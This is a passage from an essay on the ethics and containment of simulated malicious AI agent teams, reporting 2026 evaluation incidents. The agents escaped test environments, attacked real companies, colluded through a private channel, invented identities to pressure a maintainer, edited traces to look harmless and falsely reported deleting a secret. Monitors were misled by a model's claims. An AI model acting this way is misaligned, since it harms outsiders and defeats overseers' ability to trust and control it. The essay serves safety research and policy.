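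This makes it hard for anyone in a long chain of contributors to escape responsibility. It also makes very many people responsible by default, including those who wrote the gang's operating system, because they too helped to cause the thefts. Much then depends on what counts as a reason for overriding the default. The theory also fits this case imperfectly, because one act in the chain, the gang's decision to rob people, was plainly bad in itself.

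The opposing view is that blame requires foresight and some power to prevent the harm. In the model-replacement case, Happe and colleagues assume that nobody could reasonably have predicted the new model's ability or how it got past the safeguards. They argue that blaming the toolmaker would then mean judging past actions by knowledge the toolmaker lacked at the time. The toolmaker still helped to cause the harm, and may have duties that come with the job.

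The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate blame from the duty to respond. A driver whose brakes fail without warning isn't to blame for hitting a parked car, but should still stop and leave a name. Similarly, researchers who learn that criminals are using their scaffold should help the people trying to stop them, even if publishing it was a reasonable decision at the time. Distributed responsibility is a good guide to who should help but a poor guide to who did wrong, because it disregards what people intended.

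The company that trained the new model has duties too. If it upgrades a model that people already use with a popular scaffold, it can test the two together first. The scaffold's author may not know the upgrade is coming and can't veto it. None of this makes the gang less guilty, since responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide.

### Are stronger models still unforeseeable?

Whether the researchers did wrong by publishing depends on what they could have foreseen. In the model-replacement case, the answer is assumed. With a real scaffold, somebody has to judge what was foreseeable, and recent progress in hacking agents makes it hard for researchers to claim surprise. Happe and colleagues describe limited abilities in 2023, prototypes that matched junior testers in 2025, and another marked improvement from about November 2025. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute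 reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

Blame doesn't usually require exact foresight. Someone who leaves a ladder against a neighbour's open window can be blamed for a burglary without having known who would commit it. A researcher in 2026 still can't predict exactly what the next model will do or which safeguard it will defeat, but anyone who releases a scaffold designed to work with different models should expect people to try better ones. Progress in models could stall, but a researcher who is relying on that should say so and give a reason.

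As early as 2023, Tian and colleagues suggested in *Evil Geniuses* that more sophisticated models could do more harm, so they could hardly have excused themselves later by saying the possibility hadn't occurred to them.

Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors offered a different defense. They wrote that the possibility of misuse had never struck them before the invitation, even though they had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. In a passage that King's College London quotes, they explained, "We are not trained to consider it." Bostrom would give this defense little weight. He thinks the physicists whose work led to the atomic bomb were perhaps excusably naive, but that scientists who know this history would more likely be culpable if they were equally careless.

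Most people in a field can fail to consider a harm that was foreseeable. *One Study, Two Paths* recalls that Leó Szilárd, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, saw its potential for mass destruction and discussed with colleagues whether to keep their results secret. Others published, and their discoveries eventually contributed to the atomic bomb.

Evans (2022), in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, blames this partly on the way science is organised. Whether anyone asks if a tool could do harm depends on institutional culture, economics and politics as well as on the scientists. The drug company's story supports him, since two experienced researchers thought of the danger only when conference organisers asked them to. A university that never raises such questions is therefore partly responsible for what its researchers fail to consider.

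But people who simulate malicious teams can't use this excuse. They assign the criminal roles on purpose, so their research starts from the possibility of misuse. At most, they can say they underestimated how useful their work would become to criminals, and that defence is much weaker in 2026 than it was three years earlier.

Researchers also have to update their forecasts as events unfold. Bostrom recounts that the physicist Richard Feynman thought he had been right to join the American bomb project, because Hitler might have got the weapon first. Feynman believed his moral failure came later, when he didn't reconsider after it became clear that Germany could be defeated without the bomb. Researchers have a similar reason to reconsider a scaffold when a much stronger model arrives. If they have kept the scaffold on their own servers, they can test it with the new model and shut it down if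 the result is alarming. If they have released it, they can still remove the official copy and warn likely targets, but they can't retrieve copies that others have made.

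## Safety tests that reached real people and companies in 2026

The harms discussed so far begin when a criminal gets hold of something that researchers left behind. A simulation can also do harm while it is running, though people tend to assume otherwise because its intended victims are fictional. In the summer of 2026, a British government institute and two AI companies disclosed that agents in their safety tests had attacked real people and companies.

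These tests were cyber evaluations, in which testers gave an agent a hacking challenge to measure its capability. Unlike the fraud studies, they didn't simulate malicious teams, and nobody asked the agents to play criminals or plan a crime together. They still bear on such simulations because researchers who give a simulated team of fraudsters a working mailbox or browser take much the same approach. In the cyber evaluations, the researchers ordered an attack on an invented target, switched off some of the commercial product's safeguards, and relied largely on the test environment to protect everyone else.

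### Nineteen actions on the open internet

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers a routine test that the institute ran between 25 and 28 July. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents try to break into. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most that the models could do.

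In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no such actions in the 44 runs of the other five models.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files to persuade them to run harmful code. One suspicious member of the public opened the code only in an isolated environment.

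AISI found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Like the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, the maintainer had to deal with invented people without having agreed to. The Zurich researchers had at least planned the deception and submitted it to an ethics committee.

One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI had set up separate runs, not a team, so nobody had designed this cooperation. Because later agents used what an earlier one had left, the runs weren't independent, and nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this from a fresh start.

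AISI gives several causes. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the agent conclude that it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge, and near-impossible tasks may make models more likely to break rules. But agents also went beyond their task in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because AISI hadn't thought this necessary with models whose developers had trained them to behave well. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and calls the evidence mixed.

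The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour.

### Agents that were told they had no internet

Anthropic's agents had been told something different about their surroundings. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments from Irregular, the security lab behind the MegaCorp experiment.

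Each agent had a "capture the flag" challenge, which meant breaking into a machine in a made-up scenario and retrieving a hidden piece of data. The instructions told it that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it did have access. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

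| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database | Considered that the internet might be real, then reasoned its way back to a simulation |
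| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. At that point, the company blamed the way the tests were run more than the models, which had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was also encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warned that three isolated incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

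In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew much of this interpretation. It no longer thought the models had attacked simply because they believed their targets were simulated, and it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

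The main evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said that about roughly 1 percent of them. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, and when strangers' machines began installing the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

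The researchers also replayed parts of the run with changes. Adding signs that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of replays, whichever signs it saw. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 percent of replays.

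Anthropic calls these failings biased reasoning and recklessness. Its later findings about the other two models also weaken the July comparison. The research model had originally stopped its attack but kept attacking in most replays, so it may have stopped by chance. Opus 4.7 had assumed that the real company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company and the name matched. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

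### Seven hundred agents against Hugging Face

A much larger incident prompted Anthropic's review. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model, never intended for release, on a set of hacking challenges called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards but designed the test environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

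OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

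Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete as set. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets have this unintended flaw. The agents looked for a way to cheat and soon found one, but they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked.

Of these incidents, this one most resembles a malicious team, although nobody had written roles for the agents. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. The agents developed rules for vetoing one another's plans, and some persuaded others to risk failing at their own tasks so that the rest could learn something. They also created their own private channel for planning, whereas the researchers in the collusion study had given the swindlers one. One researcher whom Wijk and colleagues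 interviewed said the developers had trained the agents to work with other agents in some circumstances, which may partly explain this behavior.

The agents had not mistaken Hugging Face for part of a simulation. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and that some questioned whether it was ethical. Fortune (2026), by contrast, suggested at the end of July that the models might not even have considered what they were doing to be cheating. The doubts that Wijk and colleagues found very rarely held the agents back, though one agent refused to take part and another carried on but decided against shutting down Hugging Face's machines.

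The investigators acknowledge several limits to their inquiry. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. For some questions they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts. Because there was so much text, they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Their broad account probably doesn't depend on the model's reading, since OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own records also show the intrusion.

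According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level control over part of the company's infrastructure. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models or datasets. If they had, the damage could have spread to the many developers who build on those files.

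Hugging Face had locked the agents out by 13 July without knowing whose they were. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. Its staff tried to investigate with AI, but the safeguards on commercial models didn't distinguish staff from attackers. The staff switched to a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 events. On 16 July the company disclosed the intrusion and said it had gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

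OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, told the company and went public on the 21st. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Even so, his staff had to treat the intrusion as a crime for several days because it looked like one to them.

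### What a false briefing takes away

Researchers can reasonably tell an agent that its target is fictional, because it usually is. But if the agent was trained not to attack real companies, telling it that none are involved removes that reason to stop. This is harmless in a sealed test environment, but if the environment is open, the people and companies outside it depend on the agent's restraint.

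In an invented example, the test environment fails in one run out of 1,000, and a model that knows its target is real refuses to attack nine times out of ten. If the agent's instructions say that everything is simulated and it believes them, it will attack every time the environment fails, so 141,000 runs would lead to an expected 141 attacks on outsiders. A researcher might instead multiply the failure rate by the one-in-ten attack rate and expect one attack per 10,000 runs, or about 14 in total, but that calculation assumes the agent will know when its target is real.

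The incidents give mixed evidence about how much a false briefing matters. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents knew that the company was outside their task and most of them attacked it anyway, so a false briefing can't explain those attacks. Mythos 5 did have a false briefing, but it also had plenty of evidence that the briefing was wrong, and suggestive evidence alone hardly changed its actions. However, it gave up its original plan when it learned for certain that the system was real, and the research model stopped once it had reached the same conclusion. The safest reading is that a false briefing removes a restraint that was already weaker than researchers had assumed.

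Telling a model that its targets are fictional can also give it an excuse. If the targets turn out to be real, most of the responsibility falls on the researchers, who should have checked, just as it falls on an armourer who tells an actor that a loaded gun is unloaded. Mythos 5 had less of an excuse, because it had seen signs that its targets were real and kept repeating the assurance that they were fictional.

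A model's claim that its environment is simulated can also mislead the people or software monitoring it. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that read a model's reasoning after the event, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's repeated claim that the environment was simulated as true. Monitors that act during a run reliably caught the behaviour.

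Simulations of malicious teams usually involve much more invented detail than hacking challenges do, including the victims, their savings and the town they live in. If someone connects the team to a working telephone or mail service, or a made-up number happens to belong to a real person, everything the agent has read gives it reason to go ahead. Opus 4.7 reached a real target through a similar coincidence, when a made-up name matched a real one.

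Researchers can give the agent a more truthful briefing without claiming that its victims are real. They may worry that an agent that suspects its victims are real might refuse to play a swindler and spoil the study, but they only need to leave out any assurance they haven't checked and state exactly which people and systems the agent may approach. Anthropic thinks clear limits of this kind would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

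Instructions alone don't reliably keep a model within its limits, though. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder of the limits stopped the model 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

It's also hard to tell whether newer models have improved. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A test with no real victims can't easily distinguish a model that correctly recognises a simulation from one that would also call a real environment simulated.

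### Errors of configuration or of method?

Defenders of these tests can reply that the method is sound and that the test environments were set up incorrectly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* supports a version of this view. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by the same outside partner, which the article treats as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate failures by models. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents were also rare, involving six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

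This accurately describes how Anthropic's agents reached the internet, but it fits the other two cases less well. AISI deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the filters. It describes both choices as common practice in testing advanced models, which makes them part of the testing method. AISI did make a configuration error in the instructions for some runs, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that error. AISI says that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

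OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to escape an environment that was supposed to be closed. The flaws could loosely be called a configuration problem, but OpenAI had warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that it could continue. In early July, the agents' activity took down an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents began to get out again the next day.

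OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. In either case, people decided to keep running the tests, and better server settings would not have removed the need for that decision.

Anyone who does 141,006 test runs should expect some configuration errors, so the reply is also wrong to treat them as bad luck from outside the method. Six bad runs are a small percentage, but they led to four break-ins at one company and one at each of two others, and Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident. If a procedure is safe only when nobody makes a mistake, testers should count the rate of mistakes as a property of the procedure. All three organisations have since changed how they isolate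 and monitor such tests, which suggests that they don't blame bad luck alone either.

AISI's stronger defence is that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models come into wide use. A test in a sealed environment would probably not have shown an agent inventing colleagues to wear down a real volunteer, and it's better to learn this from a government institute that stops within the hour than from a criminal. The discovery is a benefit, but AISI hadn't planned it, and it can't justify risks that nobody had weighed beforehand. If a researcher had proposed letting an agent manipulate an unsuspecting programmer, an ethics committee would have asked about the programmer's consent.

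The reply does succeed for a team that can only write. If Ren and colleagues' fraud agents have no tools outside an imitation social network, a misleading instruction or a name shared with a real company can't lead them to contact real people. Once a researcher gives the same team a live account or internet access, its victims remain fictional only as long as every part of the set-up works.

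## How to contain a simulated attack team

How much containment a simulated attack team needs depends on what its agents can reach. If they can only write to one another, the researchers mainly have to secure the transcripts, but agents with a live internet connection can harm strangers before anyone in the laboratory notices. Sorting studies into four levels of exposure helps researchers choose the precautions each study needs.

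| Level of exposure | What the agents can reach | What could escape | Containment it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only planning | One another's messages | Text: plans, scripts and code that nobody has run | Restricted access to the transcripts and a review before publication |
| Simulated tools and synthetic users | Imitation mailboxes, markets or networks | Text and code tested on simulated victims, and any real password left in the set-up | The same, plus a check that no tool connects to a real service |
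| Real tools on isolated machines | Working computers set aside for the study | Working code, credentials and, if the isolation fails, actions | Barriers the agents can't alter, invented targets and live monitoring |
| Live internet | Real people and companies | All of these, with actions that take effect at once | All of these, plus a short list of permitted destinations and monitoring that can block an action |

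Text-only plans can't spread by themselves, so the danger is that someone will publish them, share them or lose a laptop that contains them. A fraud script rarely needs more protection than an encrypted file on an offline computer, which is how the drug company stored its list of toxic molecules.

Researchers can misjudge the level, though. The simulated software company ChatDev, for instance, runs the programs its agents write. Someone who asks it for malicious code may think the study is text-only planning, but the code could run on their own computer.

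Ren and colleagues ran their swindlers on an imitation social network with simulated tools and synthetic users. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more elaborate example. Researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, then tested it in scenarios based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated companies, but it could not reach a real one because another model generated a fictional result for every action it took. Transcripts from a study like this may still help criminals more than untested plans would, because they show which approaches worked in simulation.

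Credentials become a bigger concern once agents have real tools. An agent on a working machine might find a password, or the laboratory's access key for a commercial model, and use it elsewhere. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep such keys out of the environment where the agents work, and to block all outside connections by default except the one to the model.

### The lowest level that answers the question

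A study should use the lowest level that answers its question, because each higher level gives agents new ways to harm outsiders. A higher level improves the findings only if the question depends on what that level adds. For example, an imitation social network is enough to test whether a private channel helps swindler agents coordinate. Giving the agents real mailboxes would expose real people to fraud and add little to the findings about coordination.

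A level can also be too low to answer the research question. For example, text-only planning can't establish whether a team could break into a server, so researchers who used it to find out would produce attack plans without getting an answer.

Agents may behave differently when they recognise a simulation, a problem that also limits Anthropic's tests of its newer models. A simulation may never be enough to study how agents treat real targets, but researchers can often make an isolated network more convincing without connecting it to the internet. For example, a local store of software could have supplied the tools that AISI's agents needed to download, though it would not have reproduced the conditions in which a capable human attacker works. Researchers who want those conditions should still say which parts of the internet their question depends on, since it may be only a few websites.

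### The computer worm study

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, released June 2026) provides the fullest example of planned containment. The researchers built a computer worm driven by a language model and released it inside an isolated network. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another, so a single escaped copy could produce many more.

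Every machine on the network was a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a physical one. The worm could take control of the virtual machines, so the researchers didn't rely on any protection inside them and put every barrier outside, where the agents had no control. Several times, an agent did rewrite its own code after an attack or an attempt to copy itself had failed.

The first of the four barriers blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless the researchers had specifically allowed it. The second was a store of previously downloaded software that looked to the agents like an internet connection but held only what the researchers had put there. The third closed the remaining routes out of the laboratory's servers, and the fourth, a cryptographic check, kept the worm from running by accident anywhere else. Software continually checked these barriers and repaired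 any that had changed.

The imitation internet connection also made mistakes less dangerous. Anthropic's agents had been told they were offline when they were online. In the worm study, an agent could have mistakenly believed it was online without harming anyone.

Four barriers are much safer than one if they fail independently. Suppose each failed in one run out of 100. All four would then fail together in one run out of 100 million. But if a flaw in the host computers disabled all four in one run out of 10,000, the overall risk would be about one in 10,000, and a fifth barrier on the same hosts would hardly reduce it. The worm study's barriers are not fully independent, because they all rely on the hosts or on services that support them. Guan and colleagues judge that their precautions were sufficient for this experiment, but they recommend extra layers and hardened host software as models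 improve.

The researchers also sought guidance from their university and made sure officials knew how sensitive the experiments were and could help defend the equipment. Before releasing the paper, they told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. These conversations influenced the containment, the review before publication and the plans for access. The researchers report that this kind of work required designing new institutional processes, so another university may have none ready for a similar proposal.

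The researchers also limited the worm itself. They didn't add improvements that would help it avoid detection unless these were strictly necessary to show that the threat was credible, and they gave it no tools for removing evidence of its activity. Unlike barriers around the laboratory, these limits still protect people if the code leaks.

The public paper omits parts of the agents' reasoning method, specifics of their tools and details that aren't needed to understand the results. When deciding what to cut, the researchers considered how much each omission would hinder other scientists. Only the team can use the code, agent configurations and experimental data, but the university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to apply for access. When the paper is formally published, the team plans to release the test environment to everyone and document its containment methods.

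Releasing the environment while restricting the worm is sensible, because defenders can use the environment to test protections and attackers gain much less from it than from a working worm. The weakest part of the ethics discussion is its conclusion that the benefits outweigh the risks. Guan and colleagues give better reasons than most, but they don't estimate the benefits or the risks, or name a defender who has agreed to act on the results. Other scientists also have no settled way to examine the implementation until the access process is running.

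### Isolated machines with outside accounts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) used isolation for a different purpose, which was to keep the agents away from the researchers' personal computers. The study set up six agents as personal assistants, with no malicious roles, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to manipulate them. Each agent had its own virtual machine. But the agents had email accounts and a chat service, and they could install software and use outside websites, so this was a live-internet study by the standard of the four levels.

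One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep an invented password secret, and later pressed Ash to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox.

The next day Ash's owner asked it to post a summary of the previous day. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. According to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, the account included the researchers' names. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, and Shapira and colleagues heard about it from acquaintances outside the laboratory.

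Ash made the researchers' names public through an outside account they had given it on Moltbook. It did not escape its virtual machine, which protected their files as intended. The worm researchers had asked what might leave their experiment by any route, and a similar review of *Agents of Chaos* would have identified Moltbook as one such route.

Shapira and colleagues allowed this openness because they wanted to see how agents fail in realistic surroundings, and they found at least ten significant security breaches. A private copy of Moltbook would probably have revealed the same indiscretion. It wouldn't have shown how a stranger's agent reacted, but the study didn't need that.

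### Good practice and the failures it prevents

The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular showed that a test environment needs to be checked even when someone has said it is sealed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model look for weaknesses in the environment beforehand, with people watching closely and the internet disconnected. Ideally this trial takes place inside a second test environment, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it finds a way out.

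Researchers need to check their dummy targets too, because an invented name may belong to somebody, as it did in the Claude Opus 4.7 incident. They can look up every name, address and telephone number before a run, or use domain names and numbers reserved for examples and fiction. Invented data also limits the damage when an agent is careless. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent gave a stranger an email containing a bank account number and a social security number, but both belonged to a made-up graphic designer.

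The agents also have to be able to reach the target by the intended route, since tasks that were impossible, or seemed impossible, probably contributed to the Hugging Face and AISI incidents. AISI and Anthropic now both call for checking that tasks are solvable.

Logs should be complete and out of the agents' reach. Ash reported that it had deleted a secret when it hadn't, and AISI's agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless, so researchers who relied on an agent's reports or the traces it left would have been misled. Somebody also has to read the logs. Anthropic had the transcript of the January break-in for about seven months before it found the incident in August. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter about the incidents known earlier that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. Complete logs include the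 failed approaches, so researchers should protect the logs as carefully as the scaffold.

Before the run, the team should name a person who can stop it without asking permission, preferably someone whose own paper doesn't depend on the result. OpenAI's on-call staff let testing continue despite the security alert in June, and the company has since changed its procedure for cases where staff are in doubt. Under the system described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

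Researchers should also write their stopping rules in advance, because it's easy to explain away a warning sign during an interesting run. A rule might end the run when an agent contacts anything outside a fixed list, or when a time limit expires. The Decoder reports that two of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, told to relay each other's messages, kept talking for at least nine days. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which was ample time for a rule to take effect. Agents also need a way to stop. Anthropic found that in the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

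The last precaution is a plan for telling outsiders, who may otherwise have to treat a safety test as a crime, as Hugging Face did. The plan should specify who will make the call, which companies the agents could plausibly reach, and how the team would recognise its own agents' activity in a victim's records. AISI told GitHub what had happened before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. A team can do this faster if it already has the names and telephone numbers on file.

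### What changed after the summer of 2026

AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, and staff must justify each exception. It is adding to its cyber ranges the finer network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. It is also adding monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run. Under its new approach, containment shouldn't depend on a model keeping to its limits.

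Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also requires outside testers to state which targets and actions are permitted, and to phrase limits as instructions. If somebody has left a connection open, the statement "You do not have internet access" is false, but the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies.

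OpenAI had begun to tighten its controls on one model before it linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't captured. The company restored limited access after adding monitoring that follows a whole run, which can catch a series of steps that look harmless one at a time.

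After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed them gradually under stronger isolation, designed so that compromising one component wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. Few university teams could afford a comparable system, so they have a practical reason to prefer simulated tools.

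These changes address the failures that led to the incidents, but outsiders mostly have to trust the organisations' claims that the changes work. For example, Anthropic doesn't explain how it would find out that an outside tester had skipped a check.

METR, whose researchers took part in the investigation at OpenAI, provides some outside scrutiny. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks for its review, with an option to extend, and lets employees share confidential information with it. METR can also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic found the January incident only after collecting transcripts for METR and noticing some that its own search had missed. It has also published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so anyone can compare it with the company's account. AISI intends to have METR review its incident too, but hadn't settled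 the scope when it published its report.

All three reviews concern past incidents, and an outsider can't tell from even a good account of what went wrong in July whether the next test is properly sealed. In September OpenAI proposed safety cases, which could help if outsiders can examine them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used safety cases in industries where failures can kill people.

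The same kind of safety case would suit a simulation. Researchers might claim that their agents can't reach anyone outside the network, then list the tests that support the claim and the conditions that would make it false. A reviewer could ask why a sentence in the agents' instructions was the only evidence that the internet was off. But if a company writes the case, judges it and keeps the evidence to itself, outsiders still have to trust the company.

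Guan and colleagues recommend that independent experts review a study's containment separately from its scientific findings, with minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and an emergency stop. University teams could start such reviews without waiting for the large AI companies. If the worm researchers release their test environment as planned, another laboratory could rebuild it and look for ways to escape it, using a harmless program in place of the worm.

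## What to publish, what to withhold and whom to warn

Even if a simulation is perfectly contained, researchers can release the attacks it produces by publishing them. When simulated agents devise an attack that works, researchers have to decide how much of it to publish and whether to warn anyone first. Computer security researchers have argued about the same decision for about thirty years. People who study malicious agents have borrowed many of that field's answers, including some that don't suit their own problem.

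### The old argument about software flaws

Under full disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program publishes it immediately. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the program's maker first and publish after the maker has had time to respond. Happe and colleagues recount that practitioners argued for full disclosure, while software companies and computer emergency response teams preferred coordinated disclosure.

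The argument for full disclosure is that a company told about a flaw privately can put off fixing it, because customers who don't know about the flaw can't complain. Publication forces the company to act and lets customers stop using the program until it is fixed. If criminals have already found the flaw, keeping it secret hides it only from customers.

However, most customers can't do much about a flaw until the company repairs it, and publishing it before then reveals it to people who would never have found it themselves. If the company can repair it in a few weeks, waiting does little harm and spares customers that exposure. The researcher can also set a deadline for publication, which gives the company time to make the repair without letting it stall.

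Coordination has become the normal practice. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes it as a cornerstone of cybersecurity, and US civilian agencies have to adopt policies for disclosing flaws. OpenAI (2026) followed it for the previously unknown flaw that its agents had used to escape their test environment before attacking Hugging Face. On 21 July it announced that it had told the maker of the faulty software, but didn't name the software. A week later it named the product as Artifactory. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported the next day that a fix was in place. The case suited coordination well because one company was responsible for the product and could repair it.

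### No vendor, no patch and no date

Researchers who simulate a malicious team can rarely identify a system owner to warn. Happe and colleagues call coordinated disclosure "practically infeasible" for general-purpose hacking agents, which have no fixed target.

The researchers would have to warn several companies, not only the one that made the model. That company can close accounts that run such teams or train the next version to refuse, but the same scaffold works with its competitors' models and with downloaded models that nobody can recall. Warning several companies is difficult. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *FLARE-AI* that AI researchers came to them several times with flaws affecting more than one developer and asked where to send them. The answer was often several places, each with its own form.

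Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest 53. Eight of the systems coordinated with other organisations, and only three let the reporter remain anonymous. Many researchers didn't know that some of the systems existed. After consulting 49 experts, Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send the same report to several developers and coordinators. That would save researchers time, but the report must still describe something its recipients can fix.

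The people warned often have nothing to repair, because the weak point is a useful human habit. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) mentions criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no update can remove and nobody would want to remove.

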